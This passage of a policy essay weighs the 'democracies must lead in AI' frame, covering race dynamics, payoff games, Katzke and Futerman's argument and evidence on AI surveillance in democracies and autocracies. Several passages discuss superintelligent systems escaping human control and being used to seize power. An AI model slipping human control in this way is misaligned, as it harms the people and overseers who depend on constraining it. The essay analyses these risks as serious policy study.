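The claim that democracies and autocracies adopt AI surveillance equally is the easiest to test. Researchers can count which governments use it and compare regime types, adjusting for wealth because rich states can afford more equipment. But a simple count treats a trial of a few cameras the same as a nationwide network, and it leaves out what the cameras are for. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Norway, Bahrain and Kuwait all introduced contact-tracing apps that Amnesty International criticised as highly invasive. A count of adoption would score all three the same, although Norway is a liberal democracy and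 the other two are closed autocracies.

Comparing abuse requires knowing whom governments targeted, for what conduct, and what happened to them. By some estimates that Bequelin cites, China has detained up to a tenth of Xinjiang's 11 million non-Han people since 2016, and none of his American examples comes close. Counts of known cases probably understate the difference between democracies and authoritarian states, because journalists and auditors expose more where they can work freely. Much of what outsiders know about Xinjiang comes from leaked official documents. Democracies hide things too, as the CIA programme shows, so a lack of reported abuse is weak evidence in any country that none occurred.

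The defenders' case depends most on the ability to correct abuse, because it rests on institutional checks. Testing it would require finding out whether governments stopped abuses after they became public, how long that took, whether victims received any remedy, and whether the practice returned under another name. Pearson reports that Norway withdrew its app soon after Amnesty criticized it. A fair comparison would also need to include how Bahrain and Kuwait responded to the same report. A larger study would have to follow all the exposed cases it could find, since famous scandals are more likely to lead to reform.

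Democracies might be much better than autocracies at correcting abuses against their own citizens and still offer people in other countries little protection. The NSA mainly collected foreigners' data, but Glasius and Michaelsen note that the controversy in the United States was mostly about how far the agency had also watched Americans. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections. Yet proponents of the frame ask people in other countries to prefer a world in which democracies lead.

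## The case that the frame excludes rivals and fuels races

Someone can believe that democracies would use powerful AI better than dictatorships and still oppose racing to build it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) take this position in *The Manhattan Trap*. They would prefer a world dominated by the United States to one dominated by China or Russia, as long as the United States remains liberal and democratic. But they argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks) would probably destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

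Katzke and Futerman respond to advocates of an American crash programme like the Manhattan Project. For the sake of argument, they accept two of the advocates' assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. They then try to show that anyone who holds both assumptions should be afraid to race. A sceptic who expects AI to spread gradually through armies and economies can ignore their argument, but would also see less reason to race.

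### War, loss of control and concentrated power

Seeking a decisive advantage through superintelligence risks war. China and Russia have nuclear weapons, so an advantage over them would be decisive only if superintelligence could stop them from retaliating. An American project to build it would therefore threaten their survival, and they might attack its data centres and chip factories before the Americans could finish. They could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

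Katzke and Futerman think a rival would have reason to strike first unless it was unaware of what superintelligence could do, deceived about how close the United States was to building it, or confident enough that it would win the race. A rival that was unaware would not be racing, so the United States would have no reason to hurry. Deceiving a rival would mean hiding huge data centres, their power supply and the researchers who work on them. A rival with good reason to be confident would be close behind, so the United States would have no spare time for safety.

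This contradicts Anthropic's argument that a lead of 12 to 24 months would be safer than a close race. If Katzke and Futerman are right, such a lead would remove the rival's last reason not to attack. Bauschard supports his similar warning with a 2025 report in which FP Analytics said Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort if it believed American companies were close to building AI that matched human abilities. In a war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players who had fallen behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

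Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win, expects the opposite. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his proposal to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, because Chinese leaders will then know that they have no better option. He would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence.

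The nearest precedent, the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, fits neither prediction well. The Soviet Union built its own bomb, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project, rather than attacking or accepting American terms. Katzke and Futerman expect espionage in an AI race too. They think successful spying would shrink the leader's lead, but preventing it would give the rival more reason to use force. But the Soviet Union could hope to catch up within a few years, and a state facing superintelligence might not have that long.

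Katzke and Futerman's list of reasons for a rival to hold back is also too short. A rival that knew about the American project, was not deceived about it and was sure to lose the race might still not attack, because it feared American retaliation. Katzke and Futerman reply that it might gamble on a limited strike, which is possible but far from certain. A rival might also doubt that superintelligence would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon, in an essay for RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. Chinese leaders who agreed with Fearon would have less reason to strike first.

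Fear could still cause a war even if Fearon is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which reports Fearon's argument, warns that unjustified fears of a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. It adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and go to war on that basis. It also notes that the United States might enter the race and lose.

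Katzke and Futerman's second danger is loss of control, meaning that people could no longer constrain what a superintelligent system did. They take no position on how likely this is, but argue that if superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage, loss of control would be both worse and more likely. It would be worse because a system able to overwhelm foreign armies could also overwhelm the army of the state that built it. It would be more likely because such an advantage would require a very rapid jump in capability, since slower progress would give rivals time to copy the work or interfere with it. A rapid jump would leave developers little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked.

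Competition would add pressure to move people and computers from safety research to capability research. It could also affect how armies use AI. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites an argument by Geist and Lohn that the riskiest period comes just after AI makes a new military capability possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. States in an intense contest have an incentive to deploy the capability before that period ends.

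This part of the argument is stronger against Amodei's 2024 advice to scale quickly than against his current proposal that a country with a large lead use it to work on safety before the jump comes. For that proposal to work, the country would also have to know when the jump was coming.

The third danger remains even if the United States wins the race and keeps control of the system. If superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage over other states, it also gives the few people who control it a decisive advantage over everyone else in that state. They might be a company's executives, the head of a government project or part of the security services. A coup would become much easier, and democracy would depend on their goodwill. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the system might need to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a soldier should. They doubt that anyone could design such a safeguard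 well in a project run quickly, in secret and without public input.

Amodei shares the worry about seizures of power inside democracies and proposes limits on domestic surveillance in response. Defenders of a democratic lead can also argue that a country with courts and elections has some chance of keeping superintelligence accountable, while a closed autocracy starts with almost none. That is a good reason to prefer an American victory to a Chinese one, and Katzke and Futerman share this preference. But they dispute whether an American victory would be better than a world in which nobody had built superintelligence yet.

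### A game of racing or holding back

An advocate of racing could grant all three dangers and reply that the race will happen anyway. That would follow if the situation were a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each prefers to race if it expects the other to race. Mutual restraint and racing are then both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other.

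They illustrate this with numbers. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first in each pair, although the usual convention is the reverse. Read in the usual way, the table would make restraint the better choice even against a state that was racing.)

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. If the state holds back, its expected payoff is 10*p*. If it races, it gets 2 if the rival holds back and 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9. With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12% chance that its rival will.

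Fear of an authoritarian victory changes the result. Suppose that holding back while the rival races is worth −20 instead of 0, because the rival would then impose its rule on everyone else. Restraint is now worth 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*), which beats racing only when *p* > 21/29, or about 72%. Suppose instead that holding back alone is still worth 0 but racing alone is worth 12, because supremacy is better than peace between equals. Racing is then worth 12*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 11*p*. That is more than 10*p* for every possible *p*, so racing is the better choice however much one side trusts the other to hold back.

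| What one state gets | Katzke and Futerman's payoffs | With more fear of losing | With more desire to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It races alone | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Restraint is better if the chance that the rival holds back is | above 11% | above 72% | never high enough |

Both the original and the altered numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured how bad a Chinese or an American victory would be on such a scale. But much of the dispute about racing is over which column is closest to the truth. The three dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe are reasons to think that racing alone is worth much less than 10. Xinjiang is a reason to think that losing to China would be worth much less than 0. Both claims can be true, as they are in the middle column.

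In that column a government needs a lot of trust to choose restraint, but an agreement is still worth pursuing. If inspections made the government 90% sure that its rival was complying, restraint would be worth 7 and racing 1.9. Fear of authoritarian rule is therefore an argument for strict verification, and for racing only if verification is too weak. But even perfect inspections could not make restraint attractive to a state that wanted supremacy more than peace.

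The 2024 version of Amodei's strategy, as *The Hopium Wars* quotes it, promises democracies "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991" in which they keep the upper hand, whereas advocates of a democratic lead usually talk about fear. Because 1991 was the year the Soviet Union collapsed, a planner in Beijing could reasonably conclude that holding back alone would be worth −20 to China as well. Each government would then need to be more than 72% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

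Katzke and Futerman claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, because the required level of trust falls as the gap between mutual restraint and mutual racing widens. That is true if nothing else changes, but the required trust also depends on how much a state loses by being the only one to hold back and how much it gains by racing alone. In the table, the gap is 9 points in every column, yet the required trust rises from 11% to 72%, and then no level of trust is enough.

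One of their own examples shows how a government could reasonably decide to race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it, since 10% is less than 20%. The decision would reverse if an agreement cut the chance of Chinese development to 5%, or if new evidence put the risk of losing control at 30%.

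The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the pessimistic case that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because everyone would share the risk of extinction but only the winner would gain supremacy. A rational state would therefore take the risk as given and race. But a shared risk still threatens each state, and a state can ignore it only if its rival will create it anyway. If the rival would hold back, racing creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. The argument works best for governments that have already decided the other side will never stop.

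### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety researcher at MIT, thinks the values assigned to winning are far too high in all these versions. *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei's proposed coalition, distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. Tegmark defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He believes the race to build it is a suicide race because developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

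In the game, the payoff would be something like −100 whenever anyone races. A state that raced would be certain to get −100, while one that held back would have a chance of getting 10, so restraint would be better for any *p* above zero. Tegmark therefore relies much less on treaties than most people who want to stop a race. He proposes that each country adopt safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could freely build what he calls tool AI, which helps people with specific goals and stays under their control, but they would have to show with numbers that they could control AGI before building it. Once the United States and China both had such standards, they would have reason to align them and to press other countries to follow.

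Tegmark's plan would remove only the contest to build systems that nobody can control. It would not end military competition between the two countries, because he counts today's military AI as tool AI. Drone swarms and mass surveillance could continue, so the plan does little about the threats from China that worry Anthropic most in the near term.

Whether Tegmark's payoffs are right depends on a technical forecast. Amodei agrees that advanced AI could escape human control but thinks developers can probably prevent it. A reader commenting on the essay suggested that the crux is whether loss of control or near-permanent authoritarian rule is the greater danger. Two people could agree completely about China's government and disagree about racing solely because one expects alignment to succeed and the other doesn't. Regime type has little bearing on whether alignment succeeds, since a Chinese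 laboratory and an American one would both fail if they used the same inadequate methods.

### Enmity and the size of a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how hostility between competitors affects the precautions they take. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works as intended and a 30% chance of disaster.

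The model measures hostility between teams with a number called enmity, *e*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Higher values would mean preferring disaster to a rival's success, but Armstrong and his co-authors leave these out.

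Enmity makes teams take more risks, because a team that would hate to lose will accept a greater chance of disaster to win. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a *μ* of 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and 42% when it is 0.5. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the same reduction in enmity lowers the chance from 50% to zero.

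When everyone knows who is ahead, a bigger lead allows more caution, which also helps Anthropic's case. The team in second place can overtake by taking fewer precautions, so the leader has to limit its own precautions to keep the other from trying. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.5 is enough for complete safety if enmity is 0.5, but if enmity is 1, it gives a safety level of only 0.5, and so an even chance of disaster.

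This model supports the defenders' claim that a large lead makes the leader safer and the critics' claim that hostility makes everyone less safe. In the model, a policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would make no one safer. Chip controls might increase both, since they slow China down and Beijing resents them. Researchers cannot measure enmity between real governments, so they cannot use the model to determine which effect is larger.

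Jeff Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses another of the model's results against Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, where he doubts that a large American lead necessarily produces safer outcomes. In the model, adding teams can make the outcome safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough compared with risk-taking. But this result concerns the number of competitors, and the model's results on the gap between them support Anthropic's position.

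High enmity can be justified. If a Chinese victory would lead to permanent tyranny, a value close to 1 accurately reflects the stakes. Even then, people may disagree about how permanent tyranny compares with extinction. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, discussing whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Compton's enmity towards Nazi Germany was therefore below 1 on this scale, although most people would expect that to be about as high as enmity gets.

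The model leaves out war, bargaining and changes in capability over time, so it can't be used to judge whether a rival that had fallen far behind would attack. Its most surprising result is that disaster usually becomes more likely when teams know more about one another's progress, which complicates the case for openness. Inspectors who revealed that two countries were almost level in capability might encourage both to cut precautions. But Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

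### Talk of a race

Enmity and expectations both depend partly on what people say. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of describing AI development as a race and of an actual race. They worried that competitors would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely. They thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals. But they looked for other ways to describe the development of powerful AI that would encourage cooperation, and asked what researchers could do to help.

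Some of the people who later promoted alliances of democracies had similar worries. In April 2019, CNAS's *Killer Apps* warned that the emerging story of an AI arms race reflected a mistaken view of AI's risks and created new ones. Eighteen months later, the same think tank published its blueprint for an alliance of techno-democracies.

The game shows how words could have such an effect. With the payoffs in the middle column, both governments should hold back if each is 80% sure the other will. If speeches and strategy papers about winning the race reduce that confidence to 60%, both should race, although only their expectations of each other have changed. Each will then see the other's new data centres as proof that it was right.

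In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe this process as a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures look like threats to another and prompt it to respond in kind. They argue that talk of a race can create the dilemma as well as describe it. They also think such talk gives AI companies an excuse to neglect safety and hides options such as common safety standards, slower development and agreements on military AI, which all look like ways to lose if the only goal is to finish first.

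Arbel and Tokson also doubt that a race would have a lasting winner, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept its methods largely secret. But the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and China's DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, four months later. A leader that races ahead can therefore help its rivals follow. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads have lasted for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where success depends on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy.

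This argument conflicts in part with Katzke and Futerman's, because a rival has less reason to start a war to prevent a permanent victory if nobody can win one. Together, however, the two arguments put advocates of racing in a difficult position. Seeking a decisive advantage is extremely dangerous if AI will give the leader one, and there is much less to gain from hurrying if it won't. The advocates' best answer is that a lead could matter without being decisive. A few months' lead in finding software flaws would not let a government rule the world, but it could let it break into a rival's power grid. That would justify keeping up, and perhaps staying somewhat ahead, without a crash programme.

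Anthropic agrees with part of this criticism. In its May 2026 paper, the company warns that the word "race" can falsely suggest a finish line after which one side has won, and describes the competition as an ongoing contest for advantage. But in the same paper it still writes of a "race for global AI leadership", describes 2026 as a possible "breakaway opportunity", and warns that the time to secure a lead is limited, which would probably not reassure a Chinese reader.

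### How a moral label can exclude

The frame adds a moral distinction between the competitors to ordinary talk of a race. Governments restrict trade with rivals for many reasons and usually have to defend the cost. If Washington said it was denying China chips to protect American military superiority, its allies could ask whether the gain was worth the lost sales, and Beijing could ask what it would have to do to get the chips. When Washington says it is defending freedom against tyranny, the same restriction looks like a matter of principle. A concession that would be routine in trade talks can then look like a betrayal of the people the tyranny oppresses.

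A label based on regime type also leaves the rival no realistic way to satisfy its critics. A company can stop selling spyware, and a government can open its data centres to inspectors, but the Chinese Communist Party cannot become democratic without risking its hold on power. In the passage quoted in *The Hopium Wars*, Amodei's coalition would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off giving up competition with democracies in exchange for a share of AI's benefits. Beijing would see this as surrender on generous terms. The entry conditions Amodei proposed in June 2026 partly answer the objection, because they concern what a government does with AI.

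Ding criticizes Anthropic for considering only two futures, one led by democracies and one by authoritarian regimes, and compares this to religious dogma. The two camps are also less separate than the labels imply. Perplexity, an American company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, and once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 that engineers had retrained to remove its censorship. A policy of choosing between an all-American and an all-Chinese system would not account for products like these.

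Some critics go further and connect the label to prejudice. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, McInerney (2024) examines anti-Chinese racial rhetoric in talk of an AI arms race and the idea of a "clash of civilizations". A contest between civilisations would be even harder to end than one between regimes, because a people cannot negotiate away its culture. Anthropic explicitly rejects this way of thinking, saying that it respects the Chinese people and is concerned about powerful authoritarian governments.

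It is hard to show that the moral label itself causes exclusion. The Trump administration speaks mainly of American dominance and still wants to restrict China's access to technology, so governments can shut out rivals without claiming to defend democracy. Moral hostility doesn't always prevent compromise either. In 1990, after four decades of ideological conflict, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly pledged to reduce the incentives for a nuclear first strike, although the Soviet Union was liberalising by then. The critics' case would be much stronger if they could point to mutually beneficial agreements that a democracy rejected because of the other side's regime type.

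### Real threats and unverified promises

Defenders reply that the frame does not create the threats it describes. China's armed forces would be buying AI for drones and cyberattacks even if nobody in Washington talked about democracy. In 2017, Vladimir Putin predicted that the leader in AI would become "the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading by 2030. If a rival has already decided to compete, softer language will not stop it and could leave the public unprepared.

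This is a good reply to anyone who thinks rhetoric is the whole problem, but it does not show that rhetoric has no effect, especially on plans a rival has not yet made. Buying drones is also different from racing to superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on such a race. If they are right, what Beijing expects the United States to do still matters.

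The defenders' other reply is that restraint rewards cheating unless each side can verify the other's actions. A country that stopped while its rival continued in secret might discover this too late to catch up. Katzke and Futerman answer that a cheater gains nothing under their payoffs, since racing alone is worth 2 and mutual restraint is worth 10. But a government would still want verification if it feared that its rival had different payoffs.

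Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic that compliance with an agreement could be checked. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating also reveal military secrets. They draw on research suggesting that agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell military from civilian uses of a technology, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. They expect a superintelligence project to meet both, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and nobody would yet depend on its product. Auditors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

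But it has become harder to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. Amadori and colleagues list Meta and Alibaba among the companies openly aiming for superintelligence, and both sell AI to ordinary customers. Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, but not whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to train a far more powerful model. Katzke and Futerman admit that verification would become harder if developers could train superintelligence with less computing power or across many smaller sites.

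Regime type matters here, and it favours the frame's defenders. An engineer who discovered a secret American project could go to a newspaper or a member of Congress, at some personal risk, while one who discovered a secret Chinese project would have no free press or opposition party to turn to. The United States could therefore rely less on whistleblowers than China could, and would have good reason to insist on technical inspections. China might worry that a new American president would abandon the agreement.

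Inspections of this kind may depend on the same chips the United States is trying to keep out of China. Ding warns that tighter controls will undermine cooperation on safety, especially if monitoring devices in chips prove useful for verifying an agreement. He accepts that the controls might be justified anyway. But the more China relies on chips of its own design, the less chance Washington will have to build verification into the chips China uses.

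## AI surveillance in democracies and autocracies

How much to fear an authoritarian lead in AI depends partly on how differently democracies and autocracies use the AI they already have. Surveillance offers the most evidence, because governments have used AI for years to identify, track and profile people, and researchers have recorded which governments do this and who sells them the tools. The critics are largely right that both kinds of state adopt the technology. But the cases researchers know best are evidence against the much stronger claim that both abuse it equally, at least in how governments treat their own citizens.

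### Who has the tools

*The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein, 2019), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, was one of the first worldwide counts of countries using AI surveillance. It covered 176 countries and found that at least 75 used the technology. Of these, 64 had face recognition, 56 had "smart city" platforms that link cameras and sensors across a town, and 52 had "smart policing" systems, such as software that predicts crime. It found AI surveillance in 51% of advanced democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. Feldstein concluded that regime type was a "poor predictor" of which countries would adopt the technology.

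Feldstein, the project's only full-time researcher, worked with volunteers to review news reports, company documents and other public sources, and recorded only whether each country had each kind of tool. Feldstein chose not to score how heavily governments used the tools, because so little was known that any score would have been largely guesswork. The index also does not separate lawful from unlawful surveillance.

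Public sources probably understate both the adoption and the abuse of AI surveillance in autocracies, because journalists there can expose less. Feldstein left out eight countries where the evidence of adoption was only circumstantial. They included Azerbaijan, Belarus and Turkmenistan, which V-Dem later placed among the least democratic tenth of countries.

By 2022 the number of countries using AI surveillance had risen to 97. Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* reported that 52 of them were democracies. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2022* (Boese, Alizada and colleagues, 2022) counted 89 democracies and 90 autocracies in 2021, so about 58% of democracies and 50% of autocracies used AI surveillance. The gap would have disappeared if Feldstein had found eight more autocracies using it. About 20 countries were also too close to the line between democracy and autocracy for V-Dem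 to classify them with confidence.

The rate was higher still, at 44 out of 67, among what Feldstein calls swing states, which combine democratic and autocratic features. Buying AI surveillance may matter most in these countries, because their courts and newspapers are often too weak to prevent abuse but strong enough that governments have reason to undermine them.

The two rounds do not give a reliable growth rate. The later one also covers software that monitors social media, and it uses V-Dem's own regime classes, whereas the 2019 round based its classes on an average of three democracy scores, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology*. Feldstein last updated the data in March 2022 (Feldstein 2022, *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*), so the rates predate the chatbots and AI agents that dominate the present debate.

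Wealth could explain the democracies' higher rate. Suppose 80% of rich countries and 30% of poor ones use AI surveillance, whatever their regime type, and 60% of democancies but only 40% of autocracies are rich. Then 60% of democracies and 50% of autocracies would use it, even though regime type has no effect. Feldstein's results fit this explanation. Fewer than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had the tools in 2019, which he attributed mostly to technological underdevelopment. Military spending predicted adoption better than regime type did, with 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders using AI surveillance. These countries tend to have more money and technical skill, as well as more security threats.

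Feldstein thought that the quality of a country's governance mattered most in determining whether it would use AI surveillance for repression. He judged that quality by the country's record of human rights violations, the strength of its rule of law and the independence of its institutions. He also considered autocratic and semi-autocratic governments more prone to abuse than liberal democracies. Critics who cite his adoption figures (51% of liberal democracies and 37% of closed autocracies) to show that the two kinds of state behave alike contradict his conclusion about abuse.

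### Who buys from China

Trade records are more detailed than a list of users because they show when a country bought the technology and from whom. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in which companies in 36 countries sold face recognition and related surveillance AI to customers in 136 countries. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215). The economists started from the sources behind Feldstein's index and then searched company websites and news reports, so the two datasets overlap. They included sales to private companies, reasoning that these companies often supply governments.

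Most of the analysis compares mature democracies with a group that combines autocracies and weak democracies. An elected government with weak courts may therefore be in the same group as China, so the results can't show that elections alone make a difference.

The claim in the study's summary that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI is true only relative to their imports of other advanced technologies, such as robots. Among the 100 largest economies, mature democracies made an average of 18.2 import deals for surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for the other countries, but the mature democracies' economies were typically about three times as large. After allowing for economic size and distance, Beraja and colleagues estimated that the other countries were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to import a given advanced technology from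 a given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was 3.3 points smaller. That left a difference of half a point, so the two groups were about equally likely to import surveillance AI, much as Feldstein's counts would suggest.

Autocracies and democracies differed more in where they bought surveillance AI. Autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 deals with Chinese suppliers and 0.8 with American ones, while mature democracies averaged 1.6 and 2.4. Compared with its exports of other technologies, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. That estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no clear leaning toward either group.

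Autocracies and weak democracies seem to buy Chinese surveillance AI in response to unrest. Beraja and colleagues found that when unrest in one of these countries rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the country's chance of importing the technology in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. They found no such rise in the years before the unrest, or in imports of surveillance AI from the United States or other advanced technologies from China. However, the estimate is only on the edge of statistical significance, and the measure of unrest comes from news reports of many kinds of conflict, including threats, demands and expressions of disapproval as well as protests.

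Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest. This fits the defenders' view, but the data cover only imports, and a fair test would also include what governments buy at home. American police can buy from American companies, and Feldstein reports that police in Baltimore used face recognition to monitor and arrest protesters.

### Imports and political decline

Beraja and colleagues then asked whether the countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became less democratic. For 46 autocracies and weak democracies, they added up each country's imports from China in years of high unrest. They compared this total with the change in an index of election quality between the mid-2000s and about 2020. The index covers, among other things, whether the opposition may run, whether the media are biased and whether elections are peaceful. The change in score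 was 0.5 to 0.7 points worse for countries that imported one standard deviation more. This is a large difference, roughly equal to the standard deviation of institutional quality among such countries (about 0.6). Mature democracies showed no clear decline.

The economists do not claim that the cameras caused the decline. A president determined to stay in office may buy cameras, harass the opposition and take over the television stations. Elections would then get worse even if nobody used the cameras. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest, which supports this reading. Even by comparing elections just before and after each purchase, it would be hard to separate the effect of the technology from that of the ruler's other plans.

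Autocracies and weak democracies that bought surveillance AI from the United States during unrest also saw election quality decline, by an estimated 0.5 to 0.7 points, although this estimate is less certain. If American products are also associated with such declines, the buyer's intentions probably matter more than the seller's regime type. This weakens the claim that countries spread their political practices by exporting technology.

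Another comparison suggests that rulers who buy AI surveillance tools are harder to replace. Of the 21 countries that imported an above-average amount from China during unrest, 1 became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that imported less. With so few cases, two or three different outcomes could change the conclusion.

### Whether the tools keep rulers in power

The best evidence that AI surveillance works for political control comes from inside China. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, matched local unrest with police purchases. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*, the study used 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest.

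The effect of these purchases on later unrest is harder to measure. Police buy the technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if cameras cause protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using weather, which affects the likelihood of unrest but does not depend on what the police have bought. Weather that makes unrest more likely led to less of it in places where the police had already acquired more AI than in places where they had acquired less. AI bought by other parts of government had no such effect, so the result is unlikely to reflect a general difference between places that buy a lot of AI and places that don't.

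This is good evidence that police AI suppresses unrest, though the unrest data come from news reports. If the same local authorities became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would exaggerate the effect. The economists do not think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data are relevant to Amodei's worry about repression without enforcers, since police forces that bought more of the technology later hired fewer staff and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

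The purchases also helped the companies that won the contracts. Within two years of a first police contract that followed local unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and was three times as likely to start exporting. Political control at home may therefore be part of the reason China sells so much surveillance AI abroad.

The political scientists Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI surveillance has a weakness that better engineering can't remove. A system that predicts who will cause trouble needs a threshold above which it labels a person risky. If the threshold is low, the police will punish many harmless people and may provoke a backlash, but if it is high, they will miss some real opponents.

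Police who use software to identify protest organisers can face a sharp choice between missing organisers and wrongly flagging other people. In a city of a million adults, 1,000 of whom are organising protests, a low threshold might catch 90% of the organisers and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. The police would then have a list of 900 organisers and 9,990 other people, or about 11 other people for each organiser. A higher threshold might wrongly flag only 0.1% of the others but catch half the organisers. The list would then contain 500 organisers and 999 other people, and the police would miss the remaining 500 organisers. Better software would reduce both kinds of error, but as long as organisers are rare, even a small error rate will produce many false alarms.

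Anastasopoulos and Lian think this traps China's government in a cycle in which local officials tighten control, people protest or adapt, and Beijing abruptly relaxes the rules. Their main example is the end of the "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years until protests spread across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation. The example only partly fits the argument, because although an app rated people's risk of exposure and was used to restrict where they could go, much of the anger was about lockdowns that officials would have imposed without it.

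The argument also assumes that the ruler must worry about the innocent people on the list. In Xinjiang the authorities have detained huge numbers of people from minorities with little power to resist. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes the police database there, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines camera footage with medical, biometric, location and communications data. The data collection is advanced, but the police use simple rules to decide whom to detain, and officials can report people for donating to a mosque. A government that treats a whole population as suspect has little need for accurate predictions. The calibration problem limits a ruler more if he wants to control the majority without angering it.

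Other researchers have identified further limits of AI surveillance. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper arguing that people under repression hide what they think, so AI has less useful data to learn from. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, adds that rulers still need people to carry out orders, and that these people can refuse. The police purchases in *AI-tocracy* reduced unrest despite these limits, so the limits weaken the tools but don't make them useless.

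### Six systems compared

Sania and colleagues chose six systems from countries with different regimes and followed each from the original idea to its current use. They looked for features that enable authoritarian practices, such as links between unrelated government databases or unenforced safeguards. They gathered most of their evidence in July and August 2025. The table uses their regime types, although V-Dem has since downgraded the United States to electoral democracy.

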